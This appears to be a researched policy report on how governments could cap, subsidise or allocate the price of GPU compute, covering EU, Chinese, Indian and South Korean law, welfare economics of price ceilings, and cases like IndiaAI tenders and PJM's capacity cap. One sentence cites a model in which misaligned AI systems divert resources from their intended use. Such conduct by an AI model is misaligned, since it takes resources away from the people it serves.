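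Article 30 lets the State Council or a provincial government respond to a sudden shortage without changing the list. When the price of an important good or service rises or might rise sharply, either can cap the price, limit sellers' profit margins, or require sellers to apply before raising prices. The government of a province with many data centres could do this on its own and report it to the State Council afterwards.

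This is the easiest of the four triggers to meet. A rise from $3 to $6 is plainly sharp, and few Chinese officials would dispute calling compute important. The NDRC has used such measures before. In January 2008 it required large food producers to seek approval for price increases, and at the start of 2012 it capped the price of power-station coal at northern ports.

Article 31 goes further and lets the State Council freeze some or all prices, but only when the general price level is fluctuating violently. A jump in GPU rents alone would not qualify. There is no well-known case of the State Council using this power.

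In July 2025 the NDRC and the market regulator published a draft amendment to the Price Law. Much of it concerned excessively low prices, because Chinese companies in several industries were in destructive price wars. The draft tightened the test for selling below cost to drive out rivals, and barred companies from forcing others to sell below cost. It also let officials set a pricing formula instead of a specific price. The below-cost rules could matter to an AI company that sells access to its model at a loss. In a GPU shortage, officials would still rely on Article 30.

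China's Price Law does not authorise officials to decide who gets GPUs. The country's 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property, but only after the legislature's standing committee has declared a mobilisation, which it has never done. Emergency law also allows requisition after disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks, but an accident at a factory in Taiwan would be a weak basis for requisitioning a data centre in Guizhou.

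In practice, Chinese officials have other ways to influence allocation. The state can direct the three big telecom operators, which run large data centres, because it owns them. Officials also give private companies informal instructions. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Such instructions need no declared emergency, and companies that depend on official goodwill are unlikely to ask for their legal basis.

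### India

Under India's Essential Commodities Act of 1955, the central government can cap the price of any commodity on the Act's list, license its use, ban hoarding, and order anyone with a stock to sell it to a named buyer. Offenders can go to prison for up to seven years.

The list consists mainly of food, fertiliser, medicines and fuel. The government can add a commodity in the public interest after consulting the states. It added masks and hand sanitiser on 13 March 2020 and announced price caps eight days later. So it could probably list GPUs and cap their sale price within the first month of a shortage.

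One legal difficulty is that the government can add only commodities over which India's constitution gives Parliament the necessary power. Apart from certain farm products, these are the products of industries that Parliament has placed under central control, and imported goods of the same kind. Electronic equipment is on the statutory list of such industries, so GPUs probably qualify even though India imports them.

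The $6 rent is harder to regulate under the Act, because it does not clearly cover services such as renting out GPUs. The government could argue that its power to regulate the "use" of a commodity lets it license data centres and set rental terms as a condition of the licence. A cloud company could reply that this turns a law about goods into a law about services. No Indian government has used the Act on compute. The government has influenced GPU rents through tenders, in which companies choose to bid.

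An order to sell would have a stronger legal basis. If a broker in Mumbai held 5,000 boxed GPUs while waiting for a better price, the government could make the broker sell them to a hospital network or an AI company at the controlled price.

### South Korea

South Korea has the clearest power to cap the $6 rent. Its Price Stabilisation Act lets the government set maximum prices for especially important goods, rents and services when it thinks this necessary for the stability of the economy. The government could therefore cap the rent at $4 per GPU-hour without having to argue that an hour of computing is a commodity.

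When prices soar and a shortage of goods threatens daily life and the economy, the same Act lets the government take emergency supply measures. For up to five months, it can direct how companies produce, import, ship and distribute the goods. For example, it could tell importers to reserve half of their new GPUs for hospitals and power companies. Taking GPU-hours from an existing cloud customer would be legally more doubtful, because the measures concern goods.

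The government first used the supply power in February 2020, more than 40 years after the Act took effect. It made mask producers report their daily output and sell 50% of it through public channels, then raised the share to 80% in March. It used the power again in 2021 for urea solution, which diesel lorries need. A GPU shortage would hurt companies more visibly than households, so officials would have to explain why it threatened daily life.

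| | Who decides | Trigger | Allocation | Price | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Council, on the Commission's proposal | Chip shortage that seriously harms critical sectors | Priority orders to certain chip companies | No general power; orders at a "fair and reasonable" price | Crisis stage never activated |
| China | State Council or a province | Sharp rise in an important price, actual or feared | Requisition only after mobilisation or in certain emergencies | Caps, margin limits and approval of increases | Price caps and approvals used; mobilisation never declared |
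| India | Central government, after consulting the states | Public interest in listing the commodity | Licences and forced sales of listed goods | Caps on listed goods; unclear for GPU-hours | Used for masks; never for compute |
| South Korea | Government | Price cap: economic stability. Supply orders: soaring prices and a shortage | Directions on production, imports and distribution of goods | Caps on goods, rents and services | Supply orders used for masks and urea; never for compute |

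### What review could a company seek?

Before the Commission issues a priority order to a chip company in the EU, it must hear the company on whether the order is feasible. Once the order is issued, the company normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it, but suing does not suspend the order. A company that ignores the order intentionally or through gross negligence faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or up to about €410,000 for a company with yearly sales of €10 billion. Under the Chips Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

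In India, a cloud company could go straight to a state's High Court and argue that the order exceeded the Act or violated its constitutional right to do business. Indian courts rarely overturn the price itself. In *Prag Ice & Oil Mills v. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a cap on mustard oil despite producers' complaints that it was too low. In *Union of India v. Cynamide India* (1987), it treated price-fixing as a legislative task, so officials ordinarily do not have to give each company a hearing. The company would have a better chance arguing that GPU-hours are not a commodity, because that argument concerns what Parliament authorised.

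A Chinese company could not directly sue over a general cap on GPU rents, because the Administrative Litigation Law excludes orders that apply to everyone. It could challenge a requisition of its own property or a fine for breaking the cap, which can reach five times its illegal gains. Many companies would have a better chance appealing to higher officials. When the city of Dali seized masks on their way to Chongqing in February 2020, higher authorities disciplined the local officials within weeks.

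A South Korean company can ask an administrative court to cancel an order, usually within 90 days of learning about it. The court can suspend the order in the meantime if the company would otherwise suffer harm that is hard to repair. Lost income seldom meets that standard in South Korea or the EU, because a court can award money later. A cloud company told to charge $4 when the market rent is $6 would therefore probably have to obey while its case continued. A start-up that lost its GPUs to an allocation order would have a stronger case for suspension, since it might not survive until the judgment.

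## What does economics predict when a state body fixes the price of compute?

A government with the legal power to fix the price of compute still has to choose a method. It can cap rental prices, guarantee operators a minimum price, base prices on operators' costs, buy compute hours at auction or pay part of customers' bills.

| Method | What the state does | Use | Investment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
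| Price ceiling | Bans rents above a set level | Customers want more hours than they can get | Falls if the ceiling is below the market rent | Tends to fall, because customers accept a worse machine when the alternative is none |
| Price floor | Guarantees operators a minimum rent | Private customers rent less if the floor is above the market rent | Rises if the state buys the unsold hours | Improves if operators have to compete for customers, but not if the state buys whatever is left |
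| Cost-based rate | Lets operators recover their costs plus a permitted return on capital | Depends on which costs officials accept | Rises, sometimes beyond what customers need | Can be needlessly high, because customers pay for it |
| Procurement auction | Buys a set number of hours from the lowest bidders | The state gets more hours and other customers get fewer | Rises if the contracts are long | Falls to the minimum in the contract |
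| Subsidised user price | Pays part of each customer's rent | Rises if operators can add capacity | Rises, because operators receive more per hour | Holds up, because customers can still switch operators |

### What a $2 ceiling does

Suppose a country's customers want Q = 120 − 20P million GPU-hours a month, where P is the rent in dollars per hour, and operators offer Q = 20P. Demand equals supply at a rent of $3, when customers use 60 million hours a month. That price is close to actual H100 rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

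Economists measure a market's benefit by its total surplus, which is the most that customers would have paid for what they buy, minus the cost of supplying it. Here the keenest customer would pay almost $6 for an hour, and the cheapest hour costs almost nothing to supply. The gap between what customers would pay and what supply costs shrinks steadily to zero at the 60 millionth hour, so the total surplus is half of $6 times 60 million, or $180 million. Customers and operators get $90 million each.

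With a ceiling of $2, operators offer only 40 million hours and customers want 80 million. If the 40 million hours go to the customers who value them most, the ceiling prevents the sale of 20 million hours that would have been worth $3 to $4 each to customers and cost $2 to $3 each to supply. The average gap is $1, so the country loses $20 million.

But the ceiling doesn't direct hours to those customers. Someone who would pay at most $2.10 applies alongside someone who would pay $5.90. If operators hand out the hours at random among everyone who wants them at $2, the average hour is worth $4 to the customer who gets it, compared with $5 if the hours had gone to the customers willing to pay the most. Over 40 million hours, that difference reduces total surplus by another $40 million, to $120 million.

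Operators' share falls from $90 million to $40 million however the hours are allocated. Customers as a group gain $30 million if the hours go to those who value them most, but lose $10 million if the hours are allocated at random, even though everyone served pays a third less.

### Why misallocation can cost more than lost output

The comparison is even more lopsided for a mild ceiling.

| Ceiling | Hours supplied (million) | Hours wanted (million) | Loss from missing hours | Extra loss from random allocation |
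|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.90 | 58 | 62 | $0.2 million | $5.8 million |
| $2.50 | 50 | 70 | $5 million | $25 million |
| $2.00 | 40 | 80 | $20 million | $40 million |

Cutting the price of a compute hour from $3 to $2.90 removes only hours that were barely worth supplying. It also brings in customers who value an hour at less than $3, and under random allocation any of them can displace someone who values it at $5. Glaeser (1996), in *The Social Costs of Rent Control Revisited*, showed that when the ceiling is close enough to the market price, the welfare loss from this misallocation is always larger than the loss from reduced supply, unless the goods go to the buyers who value them most.

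In *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control*, Glaeser and Luttmer (2003) compared how much housing different demographic groups rented in New York City with what similar groups rented in cities without rent control. A significant share of New York's apartments appeared to have gone to the wrong tenants. In a 1997 version of the paper, they estimated that this cost about $200 per apartment a year. Their method detects mismatches between groups but not within them, so it could miss much of the misallocation. Officials therefore cannot judge a price ceiling on compute by checking whether operators still supply about as many GPU-hours as before.

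The United States capped natural gas prices from 1954 to 1989. *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market for Natural Gas* (Davis and Kilian, 2011) uses a model of household demand to estimate the loss from gas not going to the households that valued it most. The estimated loss averaged $3.6 billion a year, nearly tripling earlier estimates of consumers' net loss.

In the worst case, all 40 million hours in the example would go to the applicants who valued them least, and misallocation would cost $80 million, more than under random allocation. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) argue in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* that ceilings tend to produce lopsided results because a supplier that earns the same price everywhere fills the market that is cheapest to serve, then the next cheapest, and may leave the last markets with nothing.

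Albrecht and colleagues draw their evidence from the American petrol shortage of February 1974. Petrol was only about 9% short nationwide, but more than 90% of surveyed stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting sales, while Idaho and Montana reported no problems. They estimate that misallocation cost roughly one to nine times as much as the missing petrol did. The range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how much drivers would have paid for petrol when they had far less than usual. Federal rules also based each buyer's petrol allocation on its 1972 purchases, so those rules, rather than suppliers' choices, may have caused some of the unevenness.

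A cloud company under a ceiling would have a similar reason to pick the customers that cost it least. *Agora* (2025), a study of GPU pricing, found that jobs paying the same hourly rate on the same hardware differed by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources. One AI company renting 20 million hours on a single contract is also easier to serve than 2,000 university groups with small jobs, so a ceiling meant to help those groups could leave them with no compute.

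Letting customers resell their hours would fix much of the misallocation. Davis and Kilian's result depends on there being no resale market, but companies can easily sublet GPU-hours. With only 40 million hours available, however, the resale price would be $4, so customers who had to buy resold hours would pay more than the original $3.

### Investment and quality under a ceiling

The longer a ceiling lasts, the more it affects what operators build. Operators that bought their GPUs cheaply can accept low rental prices for years, but a new company has to buy at today's prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPU cost about $8,565 in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A ceiling based on older operators' costs would therefore protect them from new competitors.

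Operators can get around a price ceiling by supplying a worse product, as American candy bar makers did in the 1940s. Landlords under rent control may spend less on maintenance, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. A cloud company could use slower network links or employ fewer technicians. If a job that took 100 hours at $3 an hour now takes 150 hours at $2 an hour, the customer still pays $300 and waits longer.

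A ceiling also goes out of date quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. A ceiling set at January's rents would have ended up 26% below the market for an H100 and 62% below it for an H200. Rents for different chips can move in opposite directions, as those for the B200 and B300 did in late 2026, so each chip would need its own ceiling.

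### Floors, auctions and subsidies

A price floor of $4 per GPU-hour in the same market would lead operators to offer 80 million GPU-hours a month, but private customers would buy only 40 million. If the state promised to buy the rest, it would pay $160 million a month. The Atomic Energy Commission could store the uranium it bought under its price guarantees, but the state could not store unused GPU-hours.

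A floor below the market rent works more like insurance. If the state guarantees $2 an hour while the market pays $3, the guarantee costs the state nothing for now and makes it easier for operators to borrow. But the state takes on the risk that the chips will age quickly. If better chips push the rent of the old ones down to $1.20, the state loses 80 cents on every guaranteed hour.

In a procurement auction, the state decides how much compute it wants and lets operators compete on price. Officials don't have to guess operators' costs, but they need enough bidders and a contract that specifies things like network speed. The purchase still raises the price for other customers. If the state buys 10 million hours, the market rent rises to $3.25, operators supply 65 million hours in total, and private use falls from 60 million hours to 55 million.

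A subsidy lowers the price for customers without capping what operators receive. Suppose the state pays $1 of the rent for each hour. Operators then receive $3.50, customers pay $2.50, and use rises to 70 million hours. The subsidy costs the state $70 million, and half of the $1 goes to operators. The extra hours cost $5 million more to supply than they are worth to the customers who use them.

If operators cannot add capacity, the whole $60 million goes to the owners of the GPUs. Supply stays at 60 million hours, customers bid the rent up to $4, and they still pay $3 after the subsidy. Because memory is likely to stay scarce through 2027, a general subsidy today would probably be closer to this case. A subsidy only for university groups would help them more, because they could outbid other customers for existing hours.

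*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models compute subsidies and finds that they help consumers only when compute or data preparation is relatively cheap, so a subsidy that fails now might work later if those costs fall. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies a different weakness in subsidies meant to reward safe AI development. Because compute is dual-use, a company that gets cheap GPU-hours for safety research can use them to make its models more capable.

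### Cost-based rates and the Averch-Johnson effect

American regulators have long set electricity and gas rates from companies' costs. The company recovers its running costs and earns a permitted percentage on its capital. Applied to a cloud company, the rule would be:

(R − W) / K ≤ s

If a state body limits a company's rate of return to s, the company's revenue R minus its running costs W, such as wages, cannot exceed sK, where K is the value of its capital, such as GPUs and buildings. If r is the rate of return the company has to pay investors on that capital, its profit after paying them cannot exceed (s − r)K. Officials usually set s a little above r so that the company can raise money, which means the company can increase its maximum profit by owning more capital.

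*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that a company does not produce at the lowest cost when its regulator allows a higher return on capital than investors require. For example, a cloud company that needs to handle more work could hire engineers to improve its software for $20 million a year, or buy $300 million of GPUs that last five years. Investors want 8% and the regulator allows 10%. The company makes no profit on the engineers because it only recovers their pay, but in the first year the GPUs earn it $6 million more than investors require, so it buys the GPUs. That year its customers pay $90 million ($60 million for depreciation and $30 million for the permitted return) for work that the engineers could have done for $20 million.

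*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university lecture note, shows that in the model, lowering the permitted return towards the return investors require makes the distortion worse. Each dollar of capital then justifies less profit, so the company needs more capital to keep the same profit. When the two returns are equal, the company has no reason to prefer cheaper methods. Auditing investments helps more, and so do long gaps between rate reviews, because the company keeps any savings until the next review.

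The evidence for the effect was weak for decades. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) studied rate decisions for all major American electricity and gas utilities over about forty years. They found that one extra percentage point of return for shareholders was associated with 3–4% more capital, and later put the figure at 2–4%. Excessive returns cost customers about $7 billion a year, mostly through the returns themselves rather than the extra capital.

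So the bigger danger for compute is probably that officials would set the return too high. Utilities in the study also asked for new rates sooner when the existing return was unfavourable. A cloud company would still have an incentive to buy capital, and chips and buildings are its largest cost, far above electricity. A state body that wants more data centres might welcome this effect, but customers would be paying for GPUs that better software could have made unnecessary.

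### Weitzman's rule and a safety limit on compute

A state body may also want to reduce the use of compute because some of it is dangerous. It can charge companies for each GPU-hour, or cap the number of hours. If officials knew all the costs and benefits, they could get the same result either way. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which does better when they do not:

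Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

To apply it to safety, let q be the number of GPU-hours that companies give up.

- Δ is the expected advantage of the charge over the cap, in dollars. If it is negative, the cap is better.
- B is the benefit of giving up q hours, meaning the harm avoided. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more hour changes as q grows. It is negative, because later cuts avoid less harm than earlier ones.
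- C is the cost of giving up q hours, meaning the value of the lost work. C″ is how fast the cost of one more hour changes. It is positive, because companies give up their least useful work first.
- σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the cost of one more hour, which is the average of the squared error.

A charge is better than a cap if C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″, and worse if C″ is smaller. Suppose each million hours given up raises the cost of the next hour by 5 cents, so C″ is 0.05, and officials typically misjudge that cost by $1 an hour. A charge will then typically miss the intended cut by 20 million hours. If the harm avoided by giving up one more hour falls by only 1 cent with each million hours, B″ is −0.01, the miss does little damage, and the charge is better by $8 million. If it falls by 20 cents, B″ is −0.20 and the cap is better by $30 million.

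The choice between a charge and a cap therefore depends on how suddenly the danger grows. Harm from data centres' electricity use grows fairly steadily, which suits a charge. If a somewhat larger training run could produce a model that helps people make biological weapons, exceeding the intended amount of compute could be disastrous, and a cap is the better choice. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies. Weitzman's formula leaves out uncertainty about the benefit because that uncertainty hurts both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost.

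In AI, the value and danger of compute are probably linked. A new training method could make a GPU-hour both more valuable and more dangerous. Under a fixed charge, companies would then use more compute just when officials would want them to use less. Weitzman shows that this kind of link strengthens the case for a cap.

Kang (2026), whose main title is also *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar answer with a different argument. The regulator in Kang's model knows the average harm from a product but not which users cause it, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case. That policy is a ceiling on how much each user may consume. A tax can do better if the regulator knows that the users willing to pay most cause the least harm, because it mostly deters the others. For frontier AI the opposite seems more likely, since the companies willing to pay most for compute are also building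 the most capable models.

Kang's ceiling applies to each user, which suits AI better than a national cap because a country could halve its total compute use and still allow one enormous training run. Letting companies trade their shares of a national cap usually lowers the cost of meeting it, but could also help one company gather enough compute for such a run.

A cap on individual users or training runs sets a size threshold, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies will restructure around any such threshold. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the text that models produce, points out that a company's tax on computation halves when it learns to produce the same output with half the computation. A cap would also loosen as companies became more efficient, so officials would have to keep lowering it.

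A charge can also push compute towards more dangerous uses. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a charge on AI capacity in an economy with two sectors, where misaligned AI systems divert resources from their intended use. In one version, expanding the more dangerous sector slightly reduces the total diverted but makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Officials could set a different charge for each sector, but they would need precise data on the risks.

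### When a ceiling can help

A ceiling does least damage in a short emergency, when supply cannot respond to the price. Suppose an accident leaves the country with 40 million GPU-hours a month, whatever the rent, and the market rent rises to $4 an hour. Under a ceiling of $3, owners still supply all 40 million hours, but customers want 60 million. Owners receive $40 million a month less than they would at $4. If the hours go to the customers who value them most, those customers gain the full $40 million. If the hours go to customers at random, customers gain only $20 million, and the other $20 million is lost because some hours go to customers who value them less than others who get none.

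The ceiling therefore moves money from owners to customers without making the country as a whole richer. That may be worth doing if the customers are poor. Albrecht and colleagues cite later work by Weitzman showing that rationing can work better than prices when people's needs are similar but their incomes are not. This fits face masks in a pandemic much better than compute, because the need for compute varies enormously. If officials are worried about hospitals, they could reserve compute hours for them and leave other rents uncapped. They would also have to lift the ceiling promptly, because operators who expect a ceiling in every shortage have less reason to keep spare GPUs.

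The best economic case for a price ceiling is when a supplier has market power. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) has a simple model in which a single supplier of compute sets its price above cost and customers get too little compute. In the example, if one company owned all the data centres and had the same costs as the separate operators, it would have to lower the rent for everyone to rent out more hours. It would therefore stop at 40 million hours and charge $4 an hour. Total surplus would be $160 million, which is $20 million less than under competition.

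A ceiling of $3 fixes this by both lowering the price of compute and increasing the supply. The company can no longer gain by holding compute back, so it supplies 60 million hours. Every customer willing to pay $3 is served, and total surplus returns to $180 million.

But officials have to get the price roughly right, and it is safer to set it too high than too low. At $3.50, the company supplies the 50 million hours that customers want, and total surplus is $175 million. At $2.50, it still supplies 50 million hours, but customers want 70 million, so the hours have to be rationed. If they are allocated at random, total surplus is $150 million, which is less than under the unregulated monopoly.

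Market power looks more likely in chips and large GPU clusters than in small GPU rentals. EconoTimes found 34 providers offering H100s, so a customer who needs only a few can shop around. Far fewer companies can offer tens of thousands of well-connected GPUs, and fewer still design or make the chips. A ceiling on all GPU rental prices would mostly affect the providers that already compete.

A high rent does not prove that anyone has market power. The accident and the monopoly in these examples both lead to 40 million hours at $4, but a $3 ceiling adds 20 million hours under the monopoly and none after the accident. To tell them apart, officials would need to find out whether the owners are leaving GPUs idle or delaying data centres that would pay for themselves at $3.

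## What has happened where governments set or steered the prices of AI inputs?

No government appears to have put a general legal ceiling on GPU rents, so the predictions about a $2 ceiling have not been tested directly. Four narrower cases offer some evidence. India sets GPU rates by tender. In the United States, officials came under pressure to intervene in the memory chip market, the largest electricity market has a price cap, and the Pentagon guarantees one mining company a minimum price for rare earths.

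### India's tenders for GPU-hours

India's government has budgeted ₹10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million), or a little over $1 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission. Of that, ₹4,563 crore is for compute, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Private companies supply most of the GPUs and bid an hourly rate for each type. The lowest bid, known as L1, becomes the rate for every supplier. If three companies bid ₹290, ₹330 and ₹370 for the same chip, the second and third can offer it through the mission only if they accept ₹290.

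The mission then pays part of the user's bill, usually 40%. A start-up that rents an Nvidia B200 at ₹290.70 an hour pays about ₹174, and the government pays the other ₹116. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites a report that the subsidy covers the full cost for companies training foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build on. But its figures for Sarvam, the largest recipient, show a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of the project's cost.

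The rates are low by international standards. An H100 costs around ₹140 (about $1.50) an hour before any subsidy, roughly half what customers elsewhere were paying in 2026. In the fourth bidding round, in April 2026, the B200 rate fell 10%, from ₹323 to ₹290.70, according to Telecom Live's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender*. Meanwhile, market rents for the same chip more than doubled over the year.

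Some of the rates are also inconsistent with one another. In March 2026, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each cost ₹1,087 an hour, while eight with half the memory cost ₹3,176. One H200 cost ₹140 an hour, but two cost ₹510. In an open market, few buyers would pay nearly three times as much for chips with half the memory. The rates probably differ this way because each configuration has its own lowest bid and some attracted little competition.

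Bidders complained that their costs were rising and that the contracts were too short to support large investments. This is self-interested, but it fits the theory. A company that has to recover the price of a new GPU needs either a high rent or a long contract, and the tender offered neither. The lowest bid may also come from a company that bought a small stock of chips cheaply, and whose costs are a poor guide to the cost of installing thousands more.

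Even so, the mission's GPU count kept growing, from 38,183 around the end of 2025 to more than 45,000 by June 2026, Financial Express reports. These totals may include chips that had not yet arrived, because the mission's chief executive was still expecting about 8,000 B200s when he discussed the 38,183 figure.

At the earlier count, the mission had assigned only 21,986 of its GPUs, or 58%, even though a price well below the market should attract more customers than the GPUs can serve. In October 2026 a senior official admitted that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). One explanation is that the mission has to approve users' projects before they can start work. Another is that few Indian companies train large models, so most have no use for even a cheap GPU-hour.

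The figures for actual use are inconclusive. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the mission had approved 9.318 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects. The 21,986 assigned GPUs would use up those hours in about 18 days, and Sarvam's 4,096 H100s alone would do so in about three months. Either the total leaves out the largest allocations, or many assigned GPUs have been used very little.

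In response, the government is likely to encourage the suppliers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates, as the industry had asked. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass the hours on to users as they apply.

The second change addresses the complaint about short contracts but moves the risk to the state. Running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years gives 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹168 an hour, the rate Business Standard's source used as an example, those hours would cost about ₹7,360 crore, well above the mission's whole compute budget. Users would pay back 60% of that if they took every hour. If uptake stays as weak as the official described, the government will have paid for many hours that nobody uses.

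### The memory chip shortage

Data centres compete for memory with makers of phones, laptops and cars. As AI demand grew, memory makers shifted production from ordinary memory towards the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. In December 2025 the data company S&P Global predicted that the main type of memory used in vehicles could double in price by the end of 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*).

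In April 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from the car-making state of Ohio, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that carmakers could face disruption like that of the pandemic, and urged him to put domestic demand for memory first. El Espectador's *Escasez de chips* describes this as interest in a measure that could force memory makers to serve American customers first.

Carmakers may not need such a rule. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $150 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the car costs $150 more to make, and the carmaker will still pay because it can't sell the car without the chips. Few phone makers could absorb a doubling so easily. Huang (2026), in *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*, reports that carmakers are absorbing higher costs and changing how they buy. The better argument for priority is that once a memory maker has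 converted a production line, a higher bid may not get a carmaker any chips for a long time.

On 1 July the trade association SEMI wrote to Lutnick and the treasury, defence and state secretaries to oppose intervention. It argued that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions risk prolonging the demand downturn" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). "Downturn" is an odd word here, since demand exceeds supply. SEMI preferred long-term supply contracts, tax breaks for American production, and tax deductions or credits for people who buy electronics.

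SEMI's members include the three largest memory makers, Micron, SK hynix and Samsung, whose profits have soared during the shortage. SEMI is still right that a lasting price ceiling would discourage new factories, and it expects capacity to grow by only about 19% a year even without one. But the proposed help for consumers would also benefit the memory makers. With supply nearly fixed, they would end up with much of the money from a tax credit for laptops.

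SEMI's argument also depends on the three makers competing with one another, because a price ceiling can do some good where suppliers hold back output. Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices around the turn of the century. That history gives officials a reason to check the makers' expansion plans for themselves, though it is not evidence of collusion in 2026, when AI demand explains the high prices well enough.

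Buyers lobbied too. Nine trade groups, including those representing carmakers, retailers and medical device makers, asked the administration to support new American factories and ensure that memory reached every part of the market, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trade groups warn US gov't of strain in chip supply*. Apple wanted permission to buy from two Chinese memory makers on a Pentagon blacklist. This would increase the supply available to American buyers without giving anyone priority.

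As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have given carmakers priority or capped memory prices. A cap would have needed a new law. A priority rule would have been hard to enforce against Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of their memory in South Korea. The South Korean government has the legal power to intervene but little reason to hold down the price of one of the country's main exports. The episode therefore shows who asked for what, but provides no evidence of how a price or priority rule would have worked.

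### A price cap in the largest US electricity market

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year. An owner who commits 100 megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day receives $32,500 a day, plus the market price of any electricity the plant sells.

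Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 from one auction to the next. PJM then worked with the states' governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to set a cap and a floor for four auctions. The price has hit the cap in all three held so far. OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives PJM's calculations of what the price would have been without the limits.

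| Year of supply | Price under the cap ($ per megawatt-day) | Simulated price without it | Shortfall (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | None |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | About 6,500 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 6,831 |

According to Power Magazine, the capacity bought in the July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion under the cap and would have cost about $29.7 billion without it. Buyers saved less than the difference, because some own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

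The price cap probably caused little of the growing shortage. In the July auction, owners offered 139,595 megawatts and PJM accepted 138,318, according to PJM (2026). Even if PJM rejected the rest only because of the cap, a higher price would have added at most 1,277 megawatts from the plants on offer, less than a fifth of the shortfall. New plants could not have filled the gap either, because the supply year starts less than two years after the auction and the wait for gas turbines is longer than that. In the short run, the cap mostly moved money from plant owners to customers, as theory predicts when supply can't respond.

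The long-run effect is more worrying. Only 525 of the accepted megawatts came from new plants and upgrades. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who said the system was failing to bring new capacity online and warned of "an intervention doom loop". A capped price attracts too little investment, officials arrange a special purchase to fill the gap, and investors may then hold back from ordinary auctions in the hope of better terms from the next one.

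The cap also hides where power is scarcest. Without it, capacity around Chicago would have cost $776.69, 40% more than the $554.72 in the rest of the region. Under the cap, a developer choosing between Chicago and Ohio sees the same capacity price in both. The cap benefits data centres as well as households. By a rough calculation, a data centre that needs 100 megawatts pays about $8 million a year less than it would at $554.72. That saving is small compared with the cost of its chips, so removing the cap would have done little to discourage data centres, but households would have felt the higher price.

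### Who pays for the data centres' power?

To address the shortage, PJM would make a one-time purchase from new sources, separate from the capped auction. It would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the simulated price without the cap. Buying the full 6,831 megawatts at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, compared with the extra $13.3 billion from letting every plant earn the uncapped price. Paying new plants more than old ones therefore costs customers much less, at least if owners of old plants don't respond by closing them.

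FERC accepted most of the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, partly over how PJM would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM filed a new version on 29 October and hopes to start on 1 March 2027. PJM (2026) now proposes to assign the cost based on growth in demand from data centres and other large users. It would bill the companies that supply electricity in each area, so state regulators would still influence how much households pay.

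In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover their data centres' power costs. The administration extended it to utilities, state officials and data centre developers on 23 July, MeriTalk reports, but it remains voluntary. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October the Energy Department cited the pledge in an argument about binding rules, when it urged PJM to protect existing customers. The pledge might lower customers' bills, but there is no good evidence yet that it has.

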